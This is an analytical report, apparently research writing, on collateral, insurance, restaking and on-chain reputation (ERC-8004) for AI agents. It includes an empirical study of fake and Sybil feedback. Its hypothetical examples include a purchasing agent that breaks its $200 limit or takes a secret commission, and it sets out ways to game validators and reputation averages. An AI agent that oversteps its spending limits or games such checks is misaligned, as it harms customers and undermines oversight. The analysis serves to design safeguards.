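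The closest evidence on policy violations is still the labelling test by Hua and colleagues, which compared three models' labels with a majority vote in which those models cast most of the votes. The shop's operator might avoid needing a better judge by promising that whenever the agent mentions a guarantee, it will state whether the guarantee covers labour. A judge would then only have to check the transcript for that statement.

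## Collateral supplied by insurers and restakers

An operator needs collateral to cover penalties, and a small one may not have enough. Suppose a two-person company runs a purchasing agent for 500 customers and promises each up to $1,000 for a breach. It would have to lock up $500,000 to cover every promise in full.

Posting the collateral costs the company whatever the money could have earned elsewhere. Webeconomia's *Ether.fi abbandona EigenLayer* puts the income from staking ether at $27 million a week on $52 billion, or about 2.7% a year. At that rate the company gives up $13,500 a year, or $27 per customer. If it had to borrow the money at 12%, it would pay $60,000 a year in interest, or $10 per customer per month. A company that charges $20 a month would then spend half its revenue on interest.

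An insurer could supply the collateral for a fee. Alternatively, restaking could let the same collateral back several promises at once.

### An insurer that posts the stake

Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, propose that specialised insurers lock up the collateral on the operator's behalf. They describe a design pattern and not a finished protocol, and they report no implementation. With the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

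1. The insurer examines the agent's code, history and safeguards and sets a premium. Hu and Chen give no formula for it.
2. The insurer locks its own stake, say $5,000, in a contract linked to the agent's identity. The operator pays the premium and may put down a deductible, which the insurer can keep after a proven breach.
3. The operator lets the insurer read the agent's private logs, for example through a trusted execution environment.
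4. A customer who suffers a loss files a claim with evidence and a small bond. The insurer pays or refuses.
5. If it refuses, the customer can post a further bond, which the insurer has to match. A verifier then decides, and the loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

Hu and Chen call the structure hierarchical because insurers can build on each other's work. One might test whether hidden instructions can mislead the agent, while another checks its wallet limits. A "master insurer" then relies on both certificates and posts the final bond. A refused claim goes straight to the verifier without passing through the other insurers. Hu and Chen imagine the verifier as a decentralised arbitration service, so the weaknesses of juries and token votes remain.

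With private access, the operator doesn't have to publish its logs. But the insurer that holds the evidence would also have to pay the claim, so the design would need a rule like the one in Verifiable Agent Insurance (VAI), where a party that withholds the trace loses the case.

### What the proof leaves to the operator

Hu and Chen do prove a result about a simplified version with a single transaction. Let L be the customer's loss, G the operator's gain from misbehaving, S_A the deductible, S_I the insurer's stake, V the value of the operator's future business, B the bond each side posts and F the verifier's fee. They show that there is an equilibrium in which the operator behaves honestly and the insurer pays exactly the valid claims, provided that

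2L + B > F,  S_I ≥ L,  and S_A + V > G.

The inequality with the fee is meant to ensure that a customer with a valid claim will pursue it, but the proof counts her loss twice. If she pays the fee herself, the condition should be that her loss plus the bond exceeds the fee (L + B > F). With a loss of $40, a bond of $20 and a fee of $90, the published condition holds, yet she would spend $90 to win $60. The problem does not arise under the mechanism's rules, which require the loser to pay the fee.

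The condition for deterring the operator, S_A + V > G, matters more, and it does not include the insurer's stake. That stake compensates the customer, but the operator can lose only its deductible and its future business. If the firm in the printer example has a 40% chance of proving the breach, the operator needs at least $750 of its own at risk to deter it from taking the $300 secret commission. An operator that is about to close has no future business to lose, so the whole $750 has to come from the deductible.

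That is still far less than $5,000. With insurance, a small operator could therefore lock up only enough to deter violations, while the insurer provides the larger sum needed for compensation.

The model assumes that the customer notices every loss, the verifier never errs and misbehaviour is always deliberate. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that deletes a database by mistake. It also omits premiums and the cost of monitoring, so Hu and Chen's proof doesn't support their claim that insurers will monitor agents, which they only argue for.

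### Why an insured operator may take less care

The argument for monitoring starts from moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. Suppose that testing an agent properly costs $2,000 a year and reduces the number of $1,000 claims from five to one. An uninsured operator would save $4,000 in claims, so it has good reason to test. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it would save nothing and probably wouldn't test.

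A deductible of $600 per claim would restore the operator's incentive to test, because testing would save it $2,400, but a deductible of $400 would not. The insurer could also offer operators that test a discount of more than $2,000 and still save money, if checking that they do costs little.

This works only if the insurer knows whether the operator really tests the agent. An operator can change the agent's instructions or switch to a cheaper model the day after an inspection, and Hu and Chen list such changes as an open problem. Another is adverse selection, where careless operators have the most reason to buy cover. If an insurer charges everyone the same, careful operators will tend to leave, and the average claim will rise.

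### The Agentic Risk Standard, one job at a time

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose selling the cover to the customer instead, separately for each job. Their Agentic Risk Standard, an open-source specification for payments, collateral and claims, treats the agent's fee separately from any money the agent handles for the customer. In their example, a user called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

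1. Andy's assistant and the operator agree on the terms, including a $2 fee, and both sign a hash of the agreement. The fee goes into escrow.
2. An underwriter, the party that will bear the risk, reviews the job. It asks Andy for a premium of $0.20 and the operator for $1 in collateral.
3. Once both have paid, the settlement software releases the $10. The agent exchanges it and submits the bank's receipt.
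4. An evaluator compares the result with the agreement. If the exchange succeeded, the operator receives the fee and gets its collateral back.
5. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back. When the policy covers the failure, he can also claim his loss from the underwriter up to a limit, and the operator can lose its collateral.

If Andy declines the premium or the operator refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk.

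If the $10 disappears, the operator's collateral covers $1 and the underwriter pays $9. At a premium of 20 cents, the underwriter breaks even if about one job in 45 fails. The actual failure rate may be unknown. Hua, Peng and colleagues call risk modelling the bottleneck, and GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says conventional insurers have largely not priced their exposure to AI agents.

### A simulation with invented failure rates

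The team simulated 5,000 jobs with a median value of about $55 and an average failure rate of 15%. These figures are assumptions, not estimates of how real agents perform.

In the model, riskier jobs need more collateral, and the premium equals the expected loss that collateral doesn't cover, plus a surcharge. For a $100 job with a 15% chance of failure, a rule that sets collateral at half the job's value requires the operator to post $50. The underwriter risks the other $50, so the fair premium is 0.15 × $50 = $7.50, and a 20% surcharge raises it to $9. The user buys cover if she expects to lose more than $9 without it.

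In the simulation, half of operators refuse to post collateral at this level. Users go ahead without cover in half of those cases, so a quarter of jobs at this level never happen.

With no surcharge, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 61%. With a 100% surcharge, they chose cover for 12.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 24%. The underwriter lost 1,412 units without a surcharge and made a profit at every surcharge tested from 10% upwards.

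The loss without a surcharge is weak evidence for the paper's claim that a fair premium is too low. The simulated underwriter knew every risk exactly in this test, so it should have broken even on average, and the loss probably came from bad luck in one set of random numbers. A real underwriter would still need a surcharge to pay its costs and survive bad years. In the test where the simulated underwriter overlooked every risk, 82% of users chose the underpriced cover and the underwriter lost 67,483 units.

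The 61% also overstates how much users gain, because the calculation of their losses leaves out the premiums. If premiums are fairly priced, users as a group pay about as much as the underwriter pays out. They gain only from the operators' collateral and from risky jobs that never went ahead.

The simulation has no moral hazard because each agent's failure rate stays the same whether or not the job is insured. Failures fell by 12–23%, depending on the surcharge, but only because some jobs didn't happen. The jobs also fail independently, so the underwriter never faces a fault that affects many agents at once.

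### ERC-8210: an operator backs its own jobs

*ERC-8210*, a draft Ethereum standard, proposes a simpler arrangement in which the operator commits part of its own money to a particular job. In the spring of 2026, the draft had not yet been added to Ethereum's repository of standards.

Suppose a customer orders a $10,000 data analysis. The operator has deposited $15,000 in its assurance account. It locks $5,000 of that for this job, with the customer as beneficiary, which leaves $10,000 available.

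The analysis never arrives. ERC-8183, a companion proposal for job payments, refunds the $10,000, but the customer has also lost $4,000 on a deal that depended on the results. He files a claim with evidence. A resolver, an address with permission to decide claims, approves it, and anyone can then trigger the payout. If the contract can't pay the full amount, the transaction fails and he receives nothing until it can.

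Because the operator commits the $5,000 to one job and one beneficiary, it can't drain that money through sham claims on other jobs, as it could in VAI. But version 1 of the draft accepts only the operator's own funds, so a small operator still has to find the money itself. The draft leaves third-party backing to a future extension.

The draft covers failed jobs, disputed evaluations, and payments that fail after the work is done. In the last case, the operator is liable only if it was at fault, and the draft raises the question of how to establish that. A payment might fail because the agent didn't sign a transaction or because the network was down, and the ledger could look much the same in both cases. The draft suggests requiring a recognised attestation, which again makes the outcome depend on whoever provides it.

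A proposal in the discussion thread would also require the first resolvers to stake at least five times the largest claim they are allowed to decide. If that claim were $5,000, the resolver would lock up at least $25,000, compared with $5,000 for the operator.

Another contributor pointed out that an operator could secretly control the evaluator who approves its work. The operator could then deliver rubbish, have it approved and collect the fee, and the record would show a completed job. The author conceded that the customer's claim would fail under the current rules because nobody had formally disputed the evaluation, and proposed allowing challenges after completion.

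### How restaking works on EigenLayer

EigenLayer is a system on Ethereum that lets people pledge ether they have already staked, or certain other tokens, to support other services. They delegate this stake to companies that run the services' software. EigenLayer calls these companies operators, but they are called "node operators" here to avoid confusion with the operators of agents.

Each node operator divides its stake among services. In an example from *The Mechanics of Allocating and Slashing Unique Stake*, an operator with 100 tokens allocates 30, 25 and 20 to three services and leaves 25 unallocated, which nobody can slash. According to *Unique Stake*, by EigenCloud (EigenLayer's current brand name), only the service that receives an allocation can slash it. One service's claims therefore cannot use up another's collateral.

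According to *The Cost of Secure Restaking vs. Proof-of-Stake* (Mamageishvili and Sudakov, 2025), this protection removes the saving from using the same stake for several services. In the paper's example, attackers could steal 1 unit from one service and 3 from another. Two validators stake 2 units each. One supports both services, and the other supports only the larger. To control the larger service, an attacker needs more than half of its stake. No attack is profitable when the first validator's stake is shared between the services, but if that validator has to split its stake, the total must rise from 4 units to 5 to keep attacks unprofitable. EigenLayer's current rules require such a split.

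The same ether can still earn staking income from Ethereum while it backs one other service, but both Ethereum and the service can penalise it. In an example from Sigma Prime, a service slashes half of a 32 ETH stake and Ethereum then slashes 16 ETH. The two penalties overlap, so the owner is left with 8 ETH rather than none.

### Who can slash, and when

EigenCloud lets a service slash the stake allocated to it for any reason, without requiring proof on the blockchain. A service for AI agents could therefore act on a jury's verdict about a misleading sales agent. It could also slash unfairly, so stakers have to trust its rules and whoever controls them. During an EigenLayer Protocol Council review, a reviewer from Sigma Prime warned that a service with an upgradeable slashing contract could avoid a planned 17.5-day notice period for changes.

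After a slash, the system holds the money for seven days, then destroys it or sends it to an address the service chose when it set up the arrangement. The draft proposal *ELIP-016* introduced the delay in case someone took over the keys of an abandoned service. In *Protocol Council Evaluation*, mcurtis (2026) announced the proposal's approval in June 2026. EigenCloud's *Redistribution* acknowledges that a service has a reason to slash if it can direct the slashed money to itself.

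If a service slashes directly staked ether, the ether stays locked permanently, so it can't go to a customer. Compensation has to come from other tokens, such as those that represent a share in staked ether.

Withdrawing stake takes about 14 days, according to EigenCloud's *Safety Delays*, and services can slash it during that time. VAI's period is 30 days, so a service that used EigenLayer for agents would probably need a longer lock of its own.

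It is unclear whether any AI-agent service has slashed anyone on EigenLayer. EigenCloud's slashing guide gives no example, and EigenCloud's *Redistribution is Live on Mainnet* names Cap, a stablecoin protocol, as the early adopter. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, describes most work on trust systems for agents as local protocols, proposals or isolated prototypes.

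### What restaked collateral would cost

Restaked collateral appears cheap. In early September 2026, restaking services earned about $100,000 a week on $10 billion, according to Webeconomia, or roughly 0.05% a year. At that rate, the company with 500 customers could rent its $500,000 of collateral for about $260 a year.

Few owners would accept this if customers were likely to make claims. Even a 1% yearly chance of losing the whole stake costs its owner an average of $5,000 a year. Restaking can remove most of the cost of idle capital, but someone still has to pay the expected claims.

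Owners have already been withdrawing their stake at these prices. Ether.fi, a large staking company, withdrew almost all of its stake from EigenLayer, and its chief executive said stakers saw risk and no meaningful return. By 25 November, restaking as a whole held $6.81 billion, according to CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained* (2026).

### One stake, ten claims

An insurer could still back several agents with one stake, even though EigenLayer no longer lets services do so. Whether this is safe depends on what the stake is for. A stake meant to deter an attacker only has to exceed what the attacker could gain from all the agents together, but one meant to compensate customers has to cover all their losses that occur at the same time.

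Suppose an insurer backs ten agents with a single $10,000 stake and promises up to $10,000 for each. Each agent has a 1% chance of causing a full claim each month, and the insurer tops up the stake afterwards. The table compares agents that fail independently with agents that all run on the same model and fail together.

| | Independent failures | All ten fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per month | $1,000 | $1,000 |
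| Chance of more than one claim | 0.4% | 1% |
| Average amount unpaid per month | $44 | $900 |

One stake covers claims almost as well as ten when agents fail independently, but when they fail together, customers lose 90% of what the insurer promised them, even though average claims are the same. Bursts of failures also exhausted the larger bonds that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested.

*Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) models the same problem for pools of restaked tokens, using methods that banks use to estimate how many loans will default together. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) is more favourable, arguing that carefully managed reuse can make a network more secure. However, that result concerns attacks on networks, not whether there is enough money to compensate every victim.

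An insurer could reduce the risk of one model's fault exhausting its collateral by limiting how many of the agents it covers run on the same model, or by buying cover from another insurer. The second insurer would need to cover agents that run on different models, or the same fault could exhaust the collateral of both. A customer who sees only a certificate for $10,000 of cover cannot tell how many other agents depend on the same money.

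## ERC-8004: how an agent's public record is written

Before hiring a purchasing agent, a firm would want to know whether the agent's operator has already lost collateral because of it. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, gives each agent a public identity to which other parties can attach feedback and the results of checks. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first version, *ERC-8004*, in August 2025. The standard went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and on Base and BNB Smart Chain about four days later, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, an empirical study of the standard by Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026).

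ERC-8004 does not cover slashing. It has no function for locking up money, and the late-2025 edition on Ethereum's standards site leaves validation-related penalties to separate protocols. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread defended this choice, arguing that a bond gives too little security without a way to settle disputes, and that any single built-in mechanism would suit only some agents. A contract that slashes an operator can still record the penalty through ERC-8004, but its developer has to decide what to write.

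### An identity that someone owns

The standard divides the record among three smart contracts: an identity registry, a reputation registry and a validation registry.

The identity registry issues a numbered token for each agent. The token's owner, normally the operator, links it to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The owner can sell the token, and the record goes with it. After a sale, the registry clears the agent's payment address, which stays blank until the new owner proves control of a wallet.

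An agent's full identifier includes its number, the blockchain and the registry's address. An agent on both Ethereum and Base therefore has two identities with separate records. Its file can list both, but Xiong and colleagues point out that these links are unverified claims by the owner. If a contract on Base records a penalty, a customer who looks only at the Ethereum identity won't see it.

An operator that switches the agent to a cheaper model keeps both the number and the good reviews.

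### One feedback entry

Suppose agent 1207 has bought a firm's office supplies for a month, and the firm rates it 87.5 out of 100. To record the rating, the firm calls the reputation registry's `giveFeedback` function. The function's current fields are listed in the developer guide from Quicknode (2026), a company that runs an ERC-8004 explorer. The table shows where each part of the entry ends up.

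| Part of the entry | The firm's entry | Where it is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Value and decimals | 875 and 1, meaning 87.5 | Contract storage |
| Two optional tags | "starred", "office-supplies" | Contract storage |
| Revocation mark | Not revoked | Contract storage |
| Service used | The agent's web address | Event only |
| Link to a file, and the file's hash | A link to the firm's review | Event only |
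| Comment, task, proof of payment | "Orders arrived on time" | The off-chain file |

An event is an entry in the blockchain's log, which ordinary software can search but smart contracts cannot read. A contract that chooses between agents could therefore read the 87.5 but not the link to the firm's reasons.

The registry stores each value as a whole number with a separate count of decimal places. An uptime of 99.77% is stored as 9977 with two decimals, and a trading loss of 3.2% as −32 with one. The late-2025 edition allowed only scores from 0 to 100, but HODL FM reported that the team changed this before the launch to allow signals such as downvotes and revenue figures. The tags indicate what the number measures, but reviewers can write anything in them.

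Anyone can leave feedback except the agent's owner and the accounts that the owner has approved to manage the identity. The late-2025 version also required the reviewer to have a signed authorisation from the agent's side, which an operator could have withheld from a customer who seemed likely to complain. The current version doesn't require this, so people who have never used the agent can review it. Neither version stops an operator from praising its own agent through an address that nobody connects with the operator.

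The proof of payment names the payer, the payee and the transaction. A reader can look up the transaction and check that the reviewer paid the agent, but the registry doesn't require the proof. An operator could also pay itself from another account.

A matching hash doesn't show that a review is good, just as it doesn't show that a trace is accurate. In an early entry in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), the reviewer gave agent 14645 a score of 80 and praised its developers for standardising how agents interact. Quicknode's explorer marks the entry "verified", presumably because the file matches its hash. But the comment doesn't mention a task, and the file lacks the required fields that identify the agent and the reviewer. For a similar entry about another agent, the explorer shows a "hash mismatch", but the reviewer's score of 100 is still on the record.

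The firm can later revoke its entry, which marks the entry as revoked but doesn't delete it. The operator can't remove the entry either. Anyone can attach a reply. For instance, an operator might attach proof of a refund, or a data company might flag the entry as spam. A contract can count the replies but can't read them.

### Choosing whose feedback to count

To summarise an agent's feedback, a caller gives the registry's `getSummary` function the agent's ID and a list of reviewers' addresses, and can also filter by tag. The function returns the number of matching entries and a summary value, which the late-2025 edition defined as the average.

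A single value can easily distort an average when the registry accepts values far above 100. If three customers give scores of 80, 85 and 90, the average is 85. If a fourth address adds a value of 1,000,000 under the same tag, the average rises to about 250,000. Filtering by tag helps only if reviewers use the same tags in the same way.

The late-2025 edition made the list of reviewers optional, although it warned that unfiltered results were open to spam and Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many reviewers. The current `getSummary` function requires a list, according to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a copy of the contracts for the Filecoin blockchain. This safeguard is fairly weak, because a careless developer can use `getClients` to get the address of everyone who has reviewed the agent, then pass that whole list to `getSummary`, which leaves the results unfiltered.

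A careful reader needs an independent reason to trust the addresses on the list. A firm might count only reviews from businesses it knows, or use a list from a company that vets reviewers. Two readers can therefore get very different scores for the same agent without either making a mistake. Quicknode's explorer, for example, leaves out revoked entries, values outside 0 to 100 and entries whose main tag isn't on its list of rating tags.

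### Asking a validator to check the work

Feedback records a customer's opinion, while the validation registry is meant for checks by third parties. A validator might rerun a computation, verify a zero-knowledge proof or judge the work itself. For example, the operator of agent 1207 might want to show new customers that the agent kept to its $200 limit in March.

1. The operator calls `validationRequest` with the validator's address, the agent's number, and a link to the March trace and its hash. Only the agent's owner or an account the owner has approved can make this request.
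2. The validator downloads the trace, checks it against the hash and looks for payments above $200.
3. It calls `validationResponse` with a number from 0 to 100, where 0 means failed and 100 means passed. It can add a tag and a link to its evidence. The registry accepts an answer only from the validator named in the request.

The operator chooses both the work to be validated and the validator, so it could submit work from a good month and leave out a bad one. A customer who has found a $900 payment cannot request validation of it. A summary of validations may therefore omit the agent's failures.

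The validator can also answer the same request more than once, such as with a provisional result and then a final one. In the late-2025 edition, the registry contract stores the latest answer and its date. If the validator reports a failure and then a pass, the registry returns the pass to any contract that reads it, and the failure remains in the event log.

Validators don't have to agree on which end of the scale is good. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) is a standard for vetting agents, and wallet policies can use its risk scores. It lets providers post those scores to the validation registry. The scores also run from 0 to 100, but 100 is the highest risk. If the registry averaged a passed check (100) with a critical risk score of 95, the agent would get 97.5, while a safe agent with a pass and a risk score of 5 would get 52.5. A reader can avoid misleading averages by choosing the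 validators and finding out what each one's numbers mean.

### The validation registry has yet to reach a main network

Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on a main network by 13 May 2026, so they left it out of their study. An older copy of the official *ERC-8004* repository lists the registry on test networks.

Little appears to have changed over the following month. Contracts for the 0G blockchain were added to the official repository on 11 June, but 0G Labs (2026) mentions only the identity and reputation registries. According to Chain.Love's copy, the validation registry is still under discussion with developers of trusted execution environments and will change in a later update. Developers who rely on the functions above may therefore have to rewrite their code.

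### ERC-8294: several validators, one answer

A single validator can make a mistake or take a bribe from the operator that chose it. The Pocket Network VNI Group's *ERC-8294* (2026) proposes a standard way for several independent validators to answer the same request. In mid-2026, Ethereum's editors had assigned it a number but had not yet reviewed it for acceptance as a draft.

The operator names a contract as its validator, and that contract represents the whole network. The request includes a policy, which might require seven validators run by at least four different companies, with at least five verdicts within an hour. A network that cannot meet the policy must refuse the request. Each validator signs its verdict off-chain, and an aggregator collects the verdicts. The network's contract then writes the combined result to the validation registry with a link to the signed verdicts, so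 anyone can recount them and see how many validators disagreed.

The recount covers only the answers that the aggregator included. Suppose four of the seven validators find a breach and three don't. If the aggregator drops two of the four, five answers remain, which is enough to satisfy the policy. Three of those five found no breach, so the majority now favours the agent. A reader can't tell from the file whether the two missing validators had answered or were offline.

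Contributors to the discussion suggested that validators could publish their answers independently, or commit to them before the aggregator publishes the result. They also suggested using a formula to determine the validators in advance, so that outsiders would know whose answers to expect. The first version includes none of these protections. It also doesn't specify how to penalise a validator that lies, and its signatures don't prove that the network chose the validators fairly.

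### Recording that the purchasing agent was slashed

In the printer example, the contract takes $1,000 of the operator's collateral after the agent breaks its $200 limit. ERC-8004 has no function for reporting this penalty, but the escrow contract that holds the collateral could report it by combining existing functions. The tags below are invented because the standard doesn't define any for slashing.

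| When | Call | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | The operator calls `validationRequest` and names the escrow contract as validator | The hash of the promise "no payment above $200" |
| After the verdict | The escrow contract calls `giveFeedback` with −1000, no decimals, and the tags "slashed" and "payment-limit" | A $1,000 penalty, with a link to a case file and its hash |
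| After the verdict | The escrow contract calls `validationResponse` with 0 | A failed check against the promise |

On the main networks that Xiong and colleagues studied, only the feedback call was possible at the time.

The operator has to make the first call before any penalty arises, because afterwards it would have no reason to. The escrow contract could require the request to be in the registry before activating the promise. The request also shows that the agent's owner accepted this contract as a judge. Without it, a competitor could deploy a fake escrow contract and record a "slashing" that never happened.

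If the operator approved the escrow contract as a manager of the agent's identity, the contract could open the request itself. But it could then no longer record the penalty in the reputation registry, which rejects feedback from approved accounts.

A dishonest operator might exploit the same rule. The identity registry uses the token standard ERC-721, which lets an owner approve any address unilaterally. The operator could therefore approve the escrow contract just before the verdict and block its feedback. This would be safe for the operator if the contract has no transfer function, whereas an approved customer could transfer the identity to someone else. If the contract's code treats the rejected feedback as a fatal error, the whole transaction would fail and the operator would keep its $1,000. The developer can prevent this by having the contract slash first and continue if the feedback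 call fails.

AgentChain, a system for outsourced computing, has similar parts, according to its developers in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread. A worker locks collateral, anyone watching can dispute the result, and the loser of the dispute is slashed. The developers say the validation registry fits their system. AgentChain settles disputes by narrowing them to a single step of the computation, but a contract cannot rerun a credit card payment in the same way.

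### What a reader could verify

Another firm that finds the entry for −1000 can confirm that it came from the escrow contract. If the developer has published the source code, the firm can also check under what conditions the contract makes such entries. The ledger shows whether the agent's owner deposited the collateral, whether $1,000 was withdrawn from it, and who received the money. If the case file is still online, the firm can compare it with its hash.

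The firm still can't tell from the ledger whether the agent paid $900 for a printer, because the verifier may have made a mistake or the operator may have lost by default. So the case file should state how the case ended. If the file leaves out the full trace to protect the first firm's privacy, an outsider has to rely on the verifier's reading of it.

The entry is also easy to overlook. If the second firm asks for a summary of feedback from ten satisfied customers, the function won't include the escrow contract's feedback. To find any penalties, the firm has to know the contract's address or search all the feedback.

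### What the standard leaves undefined

The first difficulty in comparing penalties is severity. Suppose nine customers have rated the agent 95 and the escrow contract records the breach. If the contract writes the penalty in dollars, as −1000, the average of all ten entries is −14.5. If it writes 0 on a scale of 0 to 100, the average is 85.5. A reader who counts only customer ratings gets 95. The validation registry has a similar problem, because a second breach of the same promise would overwrite the first result with another 0.

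The feedback entry has no field for a pending appeal. The escrow contract could wait for the final ruling, but other customers might hire the agent in the meantime. If the contract records the penalty immediately, it should mark the penalty as provisional, and readers need to know which tag it uses. The late-2025 edition suggests tags for provisional and final validation results, but doesn't require them.

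If the operator wins the appeal, the escrow contract has to revoke its own feedback, because nobody else can. A contract without a function for this would leave the false entry in place. The operator could reply with a link to the ruling, but the −1000 would still count in any summary that included the contract's feedback. A wrong validation result is easier to fix, since the contract can submit a new answer.

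Entries also don't expire, so a penalty from 2026 counts as much in a 2030 summary as one from the week before. Ordinary software can find each entry's date in the blockchain's history and give older entries less weight. A smart contract can't do this with feedback, because the registry doesn't store the date where contracts can read it.

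## ERC-8004 in use: what the records contain

By 13 May 2026, three and a half months after ERC-8004 went live, its registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base listed 173,473 agents. Reviewers had left about 155,000 feedback entries on 34,461 of them. Xiong and colleagues collected all these records and the files they link to, and concluded that customers cannot yet use the scores to decide which agents to trust.

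| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

### Few registrations lead to a working agent

The second row counts the roughly 12,000 agents whose file follows the standard's format and lists at least one service, such as a web address where software can reach the agent. The paper's abstract calls these services "live", but the count includes agents whether or not their listed services answered, so the number a customer could hire may be smaller. Including agents that list services in files that fail the strict format check raises the shares only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

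On Ethereum and Base, the most common problem is a missing file. The owners of 53% of agents on Ethereum and 37% on Base never added a link to one. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents have a valid file, but the files are often copies. 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain, share one description of a trading agent that works on several blockchains.

The earliest registrations contained even less. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000, which were created within eight hours on launch day. Of these, 2,144 had a file link, but only 72 of those links led to a file that software could read. Many of the other links led to ordinary web pages or error messages.

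Empty registrations make the total a poor guide to how many agents are working, but they aren't necessarily dishonest. Someone may be reserving a number for later, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. One account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

### Four conditions for a usable score

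Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's average score would have to meet before a customer could rely on it:

- The entries measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile reviewers cannot move the average as far as they like.
- Each entry reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator could gain.

The registry meets none of them. This is partly by design, since the standard leaves it to other services to tell customers which reviewers are reliable. According to the paper, those services do not yet exist.

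The first condition fails because reviewers use the same field for very different numbers. On Base, 732 entries tagged "revenues" average about 1,640, while 2,946 entries tagged "trade" are all zero. Filtering by tag doesn't solve this, because on Ethereum the tag "review" covers both ratings out of 5 and ratings out of 100, so a 4 might be a high rating or a very low one.

Agents registered on two networks show the same inconsistency. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, their scores on the two networks had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. Even so, a customer could see the same agent score 95 on one network and 40 on the other.

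### One entry can erase a penalty

Suppose an agent has n entries with an average of m, and someone wants to move the average to a target τ. A single new entry with the value

v = (n + 1) × τ − n × m

is enough. In the printer example, nine ratings of 95 and the −1000 penalty gave an average of −14.5. To restore it to 95, the operator needs one entry of 11 × 95 − 10 × (−14.5) = 1,190, from an address that nobody connects with it. The registry accepts any value up to 10³⁸, so it would accept this one.

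The attack works just as well against a competitor. The agent with the most feedback in the study had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Limiting entries to a scale of 0 to 100 would stop this trick, but the operator could still add several perfect scores. To raise the average to τ it needs

k = n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

of them, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four perfect scores to reach 90. In the study, the median agent needed only one, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the network, needed five or fewer. Part of the reason is that most agents have very little feedback. The average for rated agents was two entries on Ethereum and just over four on Base.

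### Evidence of a real customer

Reviewers can attach proof of payment or a reference to the task, but they hardly ever do. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of entries on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all on BNB Smart Chain had neither.

Only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever sent a payment through x402, a protocol that lets software make small automatic payments, usually in the dollar-pegged token USDC. The paper treats the other 93.8% as the minimum share of reviewers with no payment behind their feedback. This claim is too strong, because a customer who paid by card, by ordinary transfer or from another wallet would also be counted in the 93.8%.

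Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no link to a file when the study ended. Their ratings are harder to explain, because a customer could hardly have learned from the registry what these agents did or how to reach them.

Sun and colleagues examined the 980 feedback entries on the first 10,000 Ethereum identities, the same group that Liu studied. They could read the linked files for 219 of the entries. Those files covered only 12 agents, and 198 of the files matched the hashes on the blockchain.

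Only two of the 219 referred to a payment. Both could be traced to confirmed USDC payments from the reviewer to the agent's declared wallet, although one named the wrong blockchain. Neither contained a hash of the work, so they show that the reviewer paid the agent but not what the agent delivered. This result supports the larger study, but the two papers share four authors, so it is not fully independent.

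### What a false entry costs

The median entry cost $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. At the Base price, the operator in the printer example could cancel a $1,000 penalty for about a quarter of a cent. A hundred false reviews would cost 27 cents, plus a little to set up the accounts. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, cites the low cost as a reason to limit what fake identities can achieve.

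Xiong and colleagues estimated that, among agents on Base with at least one payment the team could trace to them, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of an entry, and the mean was $16.74.

The ratio is a limited measure of the incentive to cheat. The $0.70 is past income, and a false review would not earn the operator that amount again. Few people would also bother to cheat over such small sums. If customers used the scores to choose agents for $10,000 jobs, the incentive would be much greater, but an entry would cost the same.

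### Tracing reviewers to the same source of money

To estimate how much of the feedback came from people posing as several reviewers, the team looked at where the reviewers' accounts got their first money. A new account must receive some of the network's own currency before it can pay transaction fees. If the same address made the first deposit into two reviewers' accounts, the team put both in the same group. If A funded reviewer B and B funded reviewer C, the team also grouped B and C. The same applied across networks, so an address that funded one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base linked the two.

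The test flags every reviewer in such a group. The team then removed the flagged reviewers' entries to see what was left.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On Base, this leaves 3,770 agents with any feedback at all, out of 50,985 registered.

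Some groups of reviewers behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 entries about 312 agents, which made up almost three-quarters of all feedback on the network. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they wrote 6,295 entries in their busiest 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 entries about three agents, and 89% of those entries gave perfect scores.

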